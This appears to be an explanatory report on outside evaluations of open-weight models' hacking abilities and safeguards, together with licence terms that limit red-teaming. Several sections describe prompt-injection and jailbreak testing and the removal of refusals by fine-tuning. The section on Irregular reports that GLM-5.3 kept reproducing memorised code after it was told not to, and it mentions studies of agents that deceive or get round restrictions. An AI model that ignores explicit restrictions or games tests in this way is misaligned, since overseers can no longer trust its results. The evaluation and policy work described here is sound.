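CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker at coding than Z.ai had claimed. Z.ai had placed it roughly between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. A private test is the fairer check because the answers to a public one may have been in a model's training data.

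Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well when CAISI tried to hijack it by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it handled as an office assistant. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Against software that kept inventing new attacks, it held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

### How ExploitBench works

CAISI's main hacking test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test software runs the attack and checks it against 16 milestones. The early ones include reproducing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means making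 the target run any code the attacker likes.

A model's score is the percentage it reaches of the 656 milestones across the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, or about 140 milestones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57.2%, or about 375. Two models on general sale, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 40.7% and 38.1%.

These percentages do not show how many flaws a model can fully exploit. A model that reached eight of the 16 milestones on every flaw would score 50% without completing any attack. Another that reached all 16 on 20 of the 41 flaws, and none on the rest, would score 49% with 20 complete attacks. The second model would be far more useful to a criminal, so the number of complete attacks matters as much as the average.

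### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking with 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a public jailbreak, chosen as the most effective of 30 for that model. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds criminal, so they mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose. The same leniency helps investigators. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because hosted models had blocked its requests.

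CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It tried only prompts and left the trained-in refusals in place. Suppose a downloaded model refuses 27 of 30 harmful requests. A user who can only write prompts will face those refusals, but a more skilled one can alter the weights to remove them and may get all 30 answers. GLM-5.2 could therefore be much easier to misuse than CAISI found.

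### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published the results of a joint test on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest closed models.

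K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and the institutes scored GLM-5.2 at 24%. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

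With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at a true rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%. But the simulated network has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems when somebody directed it to and had already given it a way in.

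This useful warning came before anyone could download the model, and it was also partly reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published in August, cited K3's failure to execute arbitrary code as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". However, the reassurance applied only to K3, and tests of Z.ai's next model soon produced different results.

### GLM-5.3 from launch to release

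Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the model's hacking scores the same day. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, compared them with the scores Z.ai gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in software and confirm they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

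Z.ai's model card also gives results for ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-building tasks. With six hours for each task, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and GLM-5.2 completed 39. Z.ai itself measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability and reported it before releasing the weights, so outsiders did not discover it.

According to the model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got all of the improvement from further training. CAISI measured what GLM-5.2 could do as released in July, and by August Z.ai had more than doubled the family's ExploitBench score. Few groups have Z.ai's computing power and training methods, but the example shows that testing a downloadable model as released does not establish the most it could do after further training.

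Z.ai also strengthened the safeguards during the two-week delay before it published the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai's security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. These partners are separate from the large hosts that must pass a security review under the model's licence. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights before. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral observer.

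The delay applied only to the weights. Before they could be downloaded, Z.ai was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its API and coding subscriptions. It planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

Z.ai described three protections for the model: software to screen risky requests, software to monitor the model's work, and training to make it reject malicious tasks. Only the training came with the weights when Z.ai published them in late August.

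### What outsiders added after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Z.ai had reported strong scores, but it was selling the model, so customers and governments had reason to want an independent check.

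Anthropic's results followed on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it gains if customers think open-weight models are unsafe. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and Irregular's tests provide some confirmation that the safeguards are weak.

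Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each had several stages, and the model had to choose a route, coordinate the steps and recover when something failed. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

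In another set of tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could recall the original code and compare it with the altered version. In some runs this gave it an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found.

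Those tests did not forbid using memory. Irregular then ran others in which it told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

Suppose a model finds 40 of 50 planted flaws in famous open-source programs, using its memory of the code for 32 of the 40. It might do much worse on a hospital's private software, which it has never seen. The result does not show how much worse, because the model might have found many of the 32 without that memory. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. Disconnecting a model from the internet does not prevent this, because the model has already memorised the code.

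This finding is as much about testing as about Z.ai, and a developer under pressure to announce a high score has little reason to look for such behaviour. A model that ignores an explicit restriction in a test may also ignore one when a company uses it, so Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. Other outsiders have found similar behaviour. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models.

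### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, four weeks after a report on GLM-5.2. That report concluded that advanced ability to build attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The institute doubted this would stay true, so it tested the new model. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how the test nearly went wrong.

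The institute used ExploitBench and gave scores out of 16. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, well below the 2.80 of its weaker predecessor. The records showed that this was because a model must submit its attack to a scoring tool to get any points, and GLM-5.3 never did so in 32 of the 41 tasks. The records also contained very little of its reasoning.

The institute changed three settings, which controlled whether the model received its own earlier reasoning at each new step. GLM-5.3 then submitted something on every task, and its average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's average rose to 3.37 under the same settings. For comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not tell how much each one contributed.

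GLM-5.3 reached the test's top tier on eight of the 41 tasks. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven and gained control over which instruction the program would run next on the other. GLM-5.2 did not reach that tier on any task, and Opus 4.8 reached it on one. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 each, and took roughly 74 hours.

The institute caught the problem because a score near zero did not fit other testers' reports that GLM-5.3 was good at building attacks. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The same settings had also lowered GLM-5.2's score, but 2.80 looked reasonable enough for the institute to publish it at the start of October. The comparison with Opus 4.8 still holds after the correction, because 3.37 is well below 5.22.

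The institute warned against reading too much into the corrected score. The test runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser, so a complete attack in the test would not necessarily break into somebody's computer. The flaws are also public knowledge, and the model may have seen descriptions of them in training, which is the same memory problem that Irregular found. A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability either, since an attacker can change the tools and instructions until something works.

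The institute suggested that security teams could use such results to decide which flaws to fix first. Teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, and the usual severity ratings do not show what a particular AI model can do with a flaw. If a test shows that a freely available model can now exploit a flaw, a company could check whether it runs the affected software, whether outsiders can reach it, and whether it has installed the patch. The institute has not yet tested whether this helps teams set better priorities.

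### Why testers' numbers differ

Six sets of ExploitBench results cover the two GLM models. The table converts scores out of 16 into percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July report | 21.4% | – |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | – |
| Z.ai, August | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, September | – | about 61% |
| Japan's institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | 21.0% | 52.1% |

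Apart from Japan's first run, the results are fairly close. Every tester that scored both models properly found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2. The remaining differences come partly from how testers count repeated attempts. Japan's institute generally gave the model one attempt at each task. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts and kept the best. Z.ai also used three, but counted every milestone the model reached on any of them.

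Suppose a model reaches milestones 1 to 5 on its first attempt, milestones 1 to 4 and 7 on its second, and nothing on its third. It would score five points if a tester ran only the first attempt or counted the best of the three. Pooling the attempts gives six, because milestone 7 is added to the first five. A pooled score can never be lower than the score of the best single attempt.

Z.ai's counting rule was therefore more generous, yet CAISI, a government body, got a higher score from the model than its developer did. Z.ai's figure was cautious, and the difference must have another cause, such as chance or the software around the model. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, a coding tool made by Anthropic, while CAISI had written its own version of the test for its July report.

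The two July figures for GLM-5.2 also differ, even though CAISI was involved in both. The gap is less than three points and could come from a different set of runs. It is much smaller than the gap between GLM-5.2 and either K3 or GLM-5.3, so it does not affect the order of the three models.

Averages can also hide large differences in what a model can achieve. Japan's institute found that GLM-5.3 completed seven attacks, which were worth 16 points each and made up about a third of its total points. K3 scored 32% in the joint test without completing an attack.

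### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the time between the two release dates. If an open model released in June matches a closed model from February, the gap is four months.

CAISI compares models across many tests using a statistical method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI's charts rescale ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 20% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points stronger has a 71% chance (odds of 10 to 4).

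The estimate for K3 was less certain than for other models, because it came from ExploitBench alone. Different tasks and methods also produce different gaps:

| Model | Who measured it, and on what | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 |
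| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, hacking | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a beginner with a technical background, and the hardest need an expert with over ten years' experience. UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks, because it has fewer of them and cannot always tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

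The institute puts the overall range at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either of the comparable Anthropic models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

UK AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was the first real test, and estimates differ on whether it matched the jump. An estimated gap of four months puts it level with the closed models of mid-April. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into an index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before the jump.

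The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos, probably Mythos Preview, when Anthropic asked for working attacks on individual flaws. It was much further behind the best closed models in Irregular's long, multi-stage attacks. UK AISI had seen the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which trailed by less on short tasks than on whole networks. Open-weight models may be catching up faster at building a single attack than at running a long operation, but two models and a handful of tests are too few to be sure.

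It is unclear whether the gap is smaller in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking, but Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for GLM-5.3 in hacking. Defenders who use these figures should plan for the shorter gaps, because a model's failure on a difficult test does not make a flaw any safer.

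### The thinner evidence on biology

Outside testers have published much less about biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. It answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in its answers, as they had with hacking.

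CAISI's safeguard evaluation did not grade answers for accuracy, so a model that gave a long, confident and wrong answer would look as unsafe as one that gave a correct answer. The report also includes general science tests, on which GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the best closed models, but a high score on olympiad problems does not show that a model could help somebody cause an outbreak. The results support the claim that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards on biology than American models, but they do not show how dangerous it is.

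The best-known evaluation of an open-weight model's capabilities in biology came from its developer, OpenAI. In the biology part of its 2025 worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model on relevant tasks and let it browse the web. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology.

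CAISI's test left open what a determined person could get out of the model after changing it. OpenAI's study addressed that question, but OpenAI chose the tasks, did the training and decided what result would justify release. Outsiders can download gpt-oss and try to do better, which they can't do with o3. They would need biologists, a lot of computing power and secure facilities, and they would have good reason not to publish details.

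The gpt-oss study is also dated. Its comparisons were with models from mid-2025, and GLM-5.3 is far more capable than gpt-oss at coding and hacking. It is unsafe to assume that today's open-weight models are still as limited in biology. UK AISI similarly warns that readers cannot infer other abilities from its hacking results.

### What the testers used the weights for

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 instead of using Z.ai's API, so Z.ai could not watch the tests, filter the requests or switch the model partway through. CAISI also chose the hardware and settings and knew exactly which version it was testing. It warned that tests through an API, whether Z.ai's or another host's, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

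A university group that wanted to repeat CAISI's comparison would need Anthropic and OpenAI to give it access to their closed models with the filters turned off. It could repeat the GLM-5.2 part by downloading the model and renting enough chips.

Testing without a download limited the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3. They could run only a selection of their hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They published no results on biology or resistance to hijacking, and they called the assessment preliminary. But it was ready before the weights came out, while CAISI's fuller reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after those models could be downloaded.

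The testers made little use of the deeper access that supporters of open release value most. CAISI did not alter GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals. UK AISI did no special work to bring out the models' full abilities, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 exactly as Z.ai had released it, and the crucial change in Japan was to the test software. The testers could in principle have done all of this on a hosted model if the developer had turned off its filters and kept the version fixed. Of the evaluations described here, only OpenAI's study of gpt-oss clearly depended on retraining a model, and OpenAI did that study before releasing the weights.

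Ordinary prompting already produced serious results from GLM-5.3, and its refusals barely hindered testers, so they had less need to retrain the model, which is expensive at that size. Retraining tests would matter more for a model that looked safe as released, because testers would need to check whether it stayed safe after a few days of hostile training.

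## Whether licences allow researchers to test

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can red-team it, but the licence may not permit every kind of test. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do not limit what people use a model for, so a tester only has to obey the general law. Several custom licences contain restrictions that, read literally, cover ordinary safety testing, and these apply equally to PhD students and giant companies. Meta, Google and Nvidia wrote some of the strictest terms, which still apply to their older models, although their newer ones have looser licences.

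### Three kinds of restriction

Developers restrict testing by banning harmful uses, the circumvention of a model's safeguards, and the use of its outputs to improve other models. The harmful-use bans are usually in an acceptable-use policy. Developers also list unsuitable uses in model cards, the documents that describe their models, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards are not legally binding.

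| Terms | Harmful uses | Circumventing safeguards | Improving other models | Looser terms for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Banned | No ban | Banned for other large language models | Yes |
| Llama 4 | Banned | Banned | Allowed, with a naming duty | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Nvidia Open Model License (October 2025) | Covered by separate ethics terms | Ends the licence, unless the user adds a similar safeguard | Allowed | Yes, a new agreement in April 2026 |
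| MiniMax M3 | Five kinds banned | No ban | Allowed | No |
| gpt-oss | Only illegal uses banned | No ban | Allowed | No |

The bans on circumvention are newer than the bans on harmful uses. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* ban a long list of harmful uses but do not mention removing safeguards. Meta had added a ban on circumvention by Llama 3.2, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids users to do anything "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

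Nvidia added a similar rule and then dropped it. Its June 2024 licence had no clause on guardrails, Nvidia's word for safeguards. By April 2025, anyone who bypassed a guardrail in one of Nvidia's models automatically lost their rights under the licence. Nvidia softened the clause in October 2025, letting users keep their rights if they put in a "substantially similar" guardrail suited to their use. The agreement Nvidia released in April 2026 has no guardrail clause and no list of harmful uses, and Nvidia cannot revoke the rights granted under it.

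Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, from February 2024, goes further than Meta's. It forbids attempts to get round safety filters and forbids users to "intentionally drive" the model to break the policy, which is essentially what red-teamers do. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* applies the same rule to the company's health models.

None of the terms in the table has a general exception for safety research, though gpt-oss hardly needs one. The Gemma policy makes an exception for scientific work only in its ban on sexual content. Google's broader *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions on scientific grounds, at Google's discretion. Meta's Llama 4 policy gives an address for reporting risky content that the model produces, so Meta expects people to come across such content, but it does not promise to take no action against people who deliberately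 look for it.

MiniMax comes closest to an exception. Its M3 licence allows free use for any non-commercial purpose, which covers most academic testing, but the five banned uses apply to academics too. Another MiniMax licence from 2026 expressly permits non-commercial research by academics and non-profits. A security firm that sells reports on M3 is probably a commercial user under MiniMax's definition, but the notice and naming duties are a minor burden for a small firm.

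Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. A researcher living in the EU therefore has no licence to test these models, even if the test is harmless.

### A biology test, step by step

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a model gives dangerous biological help. The group works in three steps:

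1. It asks the released model 200 questions about growing and spreading a pathogen, and counts the refusals.
2. It fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals, asks the questions again, and has biologists judge the answers.
3. It uses the answers to train a small language model that can grade other models' answers for danger.

Nobody in the group makes a pathogen, and it publishes only the scores.

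The questions in the first step may already breach the Llama 4 policy. It bans "use of Llama 4 related to" materials or activities covered by the US law against biological weapons. Taken literally, that includes asking about such a weapon to check that the model refuses. A court might read the ban more narrowly, because it appears in a list of activities that present a risk of death or injury, and a careful test presents very little such risk.

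With an older Gemma model, how clearly the group is in breach depends on the result of the first step. The group has driven the model to break the policy if the model explains how to commit a crime, but not if it refuses all 200 questions. The group is therefore most clearly in breach when it has found something worth reporting.

MiniMax M3's licence bans generating content that the law prohibits, so whether it allows a group's tests depends on the law where the group works. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a usage policy alongside its Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The policy is two sentences long, and its only requirement is to obey applicable law.

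Removing the refusals in the second step clearly breaches the Llama 4 and older Gemma policies. Under Nvidia's October 2025 licence, the group would lose its rights unless it replaced the refusals with a similar guardrail, which would defeat the purpose of the test. It could argue that a locked laboratory with no internet connection is an appropriate guardrail for this work, but the argument might fail because a locked laboratory is not very similar to a trained refusal. The Llama 2, Llama 3, MiniMax M3 and gpt-oss terms have no separate ban on removing refusals.

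Training the grader in the third step on Llama's answers would breach the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, which forbid using those answers to improve another language model. The other terms in the table allow this training.

Under a plain MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, the group could take all three steps without breaching the licence, though laws on weapons, hacking and dangerous materials would still apply. CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 when it was under the MIT License, so neither needed an exception. GLM-5.3's security review applies only to very large hosting groups, so a university can test that model just as freely. The open-weight models that scored highest in this year's hacking tests therefore have some of the least restrictive terms for ordinary testers.

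Sharing an altered model can create further obligations. Suppose the group wants to publish the model it altered to remove refusals, so that other teams can repeat the second step. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* require anyone who passes on an altered model to include the list of forbidden uses in an enforceable agreement. Nvidia's licences require users to cover the company against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of a model. If a criminal used the group's version of an Nvidia model and a victim sued Nvidia, the university might have to pay. Nvidia kept this term in its April 2026 agreement, so some legal risk remains despite looser rules on testing.

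### Safety work that improves another model

Meta may have been thinking of competitors when it banned the use of Llama 2 to improve other large language models, but many safety projects also use one model to improve another. In an online discussion in 2023, one participant listed three kinds of project that the ban would block if they involved models outside the Llama 2 family:

- Having Llama 2 judge another model's answers, then training that model on the judgements. Researchers use this method to study how models learn to follow written principles, among other things.
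- Having Llama 2 describe what the parts of a smaller model respond to, if the descriptions help to improve the smaller model.
- Fine-tuning a small model on text that Llama 2 has written, as a quick check on whether a new technique shows any promise.

The same person expected many individuals to go ahead anyway, since people had widely ignored the licence of the first Llama model. But an organisation would take a greater risk, especially if Meta had a reason to cause it legal trouble. A research institute is a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a student because it has money and a reputation, and it probably has a lawyer who reads licences before projects start.

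The ban did not stop anyone from measuring how dangerous Llama 2 was, but it limited what researchers could do next. A group would be in breach of the licence if it used Llama 2 to write 10,000 jailbreak prompts and then trained another company's model to resist them, even though this would make the other model safer.

Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Since then its Llama licences have allowed people to train other models on Llama's outputs, but anyone who distributes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The group in the biology example could train its grader on Llama 4's answers and use it privately under any name. If the group published the grader, it would need a name like "Llama-BioGrader", which might be annoying but would not block the research.

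Google's older Gemma terms do not ban training other models on Gemma's outputs. But if someone does this to make a model perform similarly to Gemma, Google counts the result as a "Model Derivative", and the prohibited-use policy applies to it. A grader that only scores answers probably falls outside that definition. The Nvidia Community Model License has a ban much like Llama 2's, though a researcher can get permission by email.

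### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which protects good-faith outside testers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. A company could let universities or other independent bodies vet people who claim to be researchers, and offer a fair appeal to anyone whose account it had suspended.

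People who download a model already have most of the protection of a technical safe harbour, because they have no account that the developer could suspend. They still need a legal safe harbour if the licence bans part of their work.

A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. The shared system would be especially useful for open-weight models, because a jailbreak for a popular model may also work on hundreds of fine-tuned copies, and the tester has no practical way to contact everyone who runs them.

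HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive conflicting terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A bank that adopted it for a chatbot built on Llama 4 could not sue a tester who followed the rules, but it would have no power to waive Meta's policy.

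The developer of an open-weight model could solve the problem by adding a sentence or two to its acceptable-use policy, permitting anyone to test the model and remove its safeguards for research, provided they keep altered copies secure and report serious dangers. Criminals might pretend to be researchers, but if they have the weights they can already ignore the policy. The developer could still take action against anyone who used the exception in bad faith.

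Meta, Google and Nvidia have moved to licence terms with few or no use restrictions. This works better for testers than a safe harbour, because they do not have to prove good faith. The new terms do not cover older models, which researchers often need for comparisons over time. The companies could fix this by applying the new terms to those models too.

### The request for a US copyright exemption

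Testers have also asked the US government for legal protection. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress makes the final decision. Security researchers already had an exemption but were not sure it covered tests for problems such as bias.

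In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (HPC) and others asked the Office to include research into other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that such research was valuable, and NTIA, which the Office must consult, supported enabling it. Opponents included the bodies that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared the exemption would cover disc players with AI features.

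The U.S. Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that companies' terms of service and control over accounts hindered the researchers, rather than the law, and that an exemption would not change those terms or that control. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

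According to the Office, a banned researcher who opens a new account is still logging in with a valid password, which most district courts that have considered the question do not count as circumvention. A researcher who waits between requests to stay under a usage limit is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do this. The Office said it was not endorsing new accounts opened to break a company's terms, and had found only that section 1201 did not apply.

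Although the Copyright Office refused the request, it confirmed that common research techniques did not violate section 1201, as the HPC had repeatedly asked it to do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the refusal for that reason.

The decision has little direct effect on people who test downloaded models, because the Office limited its analysis to hosted services. It did so partly because the supporters had mentioned research on Llama 2 and other open models without identifying any case in which the law had hindered it. These testers could still benefit from the opponents' argument that bypassing a model's guardrails gives nobody more access to the underlying copyrighted work. That argument is even more persuasive for a downloaded model, because the tester already has the whole file before removing any refusals.

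The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering a new round of requests for exemptions from section 1201. It grouped them into ten classes on 28 October 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The first comments are due on 7 December and replies by 22 March 2027. Any resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office had invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was harming their work, and had suggested that Congress might want to act. An exemption would not protect anyone from a breach-of-contract claim.

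### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

A developer could sue a tester for copyright infringement, arguing that the tester broke the licence's conditions and was therefore copying the weights without permission. Or it could sue on the grounds that the tester agreed to a contract and broke it.

The copyright claim works only if copyright protects model weights, which the US Copyright Office also treated as unsettled in 2024. Even if it does, the tester could plead fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The Office thought all four fair use factors would favour the researchers if the question arose. But it was considering people who send prompts to a hosted service and copy very little of it. Someone who downloads a model copies all of it, so a court might weigh at least one factor differently.

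The contract claim does not depend on copyright. Meta's, Google's and Nvidia's custom terms state that anyone who uses the model agrees to them. The tester might reply that they got the weights from a third party and never saw the terms. The developer would also need to seek a legal remedy worth having. If a university showed that Llama 4 answers dangerous questions after an afternoon of fine-tuning, Meta might struggle to prove that the breach itself, rather than the bad publicity, had cost it money.

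Losing the licence could hurt a tester more than paying damages. Under the older Gemma terms, Google can end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and everything derived from it. That would be a serious loss for a laboratory with three doctoral theses built on Gemma. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to reach a copy on an offline machine.

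Developers are also more likely to notice honest testers than dishonest users. Suppose 1,000 people remove Llama 4's refusals, and ten of them publish papers about it. Meta can easily identify those ten, though it has the least reason to stop them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) observes that companies enforce acceptable-use policies unevenly across digital technologies generally. Researchers therefore have to guess whether a company will tolerate a test, and it might be less tolerant if the result is embarrassing.

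In the 2024 copyright proceeding, researchers had a good opportunity to cite lawsuits against people who had tested downloadable models, but the Office's account of the evidence mentions none. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued in a letter that the Office had never required lawsuits or legal threats as proof of harm. They cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that independent testers feared legal risks. Their argument is reasonable, because a project can't lead to a lawsuit if a university's lawyers veto it.

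However, the fear seems to have affected work on hosted models more than work on downloaded ones. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' finding that independent evaluation was concentrated on Meta's open models, because researchers could test them locally without the risk of losing an account. Researchers preferred Llama to hosted models even though Meta's licence at the time banned many harmful uses and did not let them use Llama to improve other models.

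## What changes when large firms are kept out

Clauses that restrict large firms can affect who tests a model, who sells access to it and how easily people can misuse it. The clauses for Llama 2 and Devstral 2 can stop a large company's safety team from running the model at all. The clauses for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 restrict only commercial use, and Amazon still sells access to both models and shares the revenue with their developers.

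### Five testers and four licences

Imagine that five testers want to know whether a model would help someone break into a hospital's computers:

- A university group, whose university has revenue of $1.2 billion a year.
- A government institute that tests AI models.
- A small security firm with revenue of $4 million a year, which sells its test reports.
- A safety researcher at a consumer platform, which had 900 million monthly users in June 2023 and has revenue of $30 billion a year.
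- A model developer that sells access to its own models. It had 200 million monthly users in June 2023 and has revenue of $15 billion a year.

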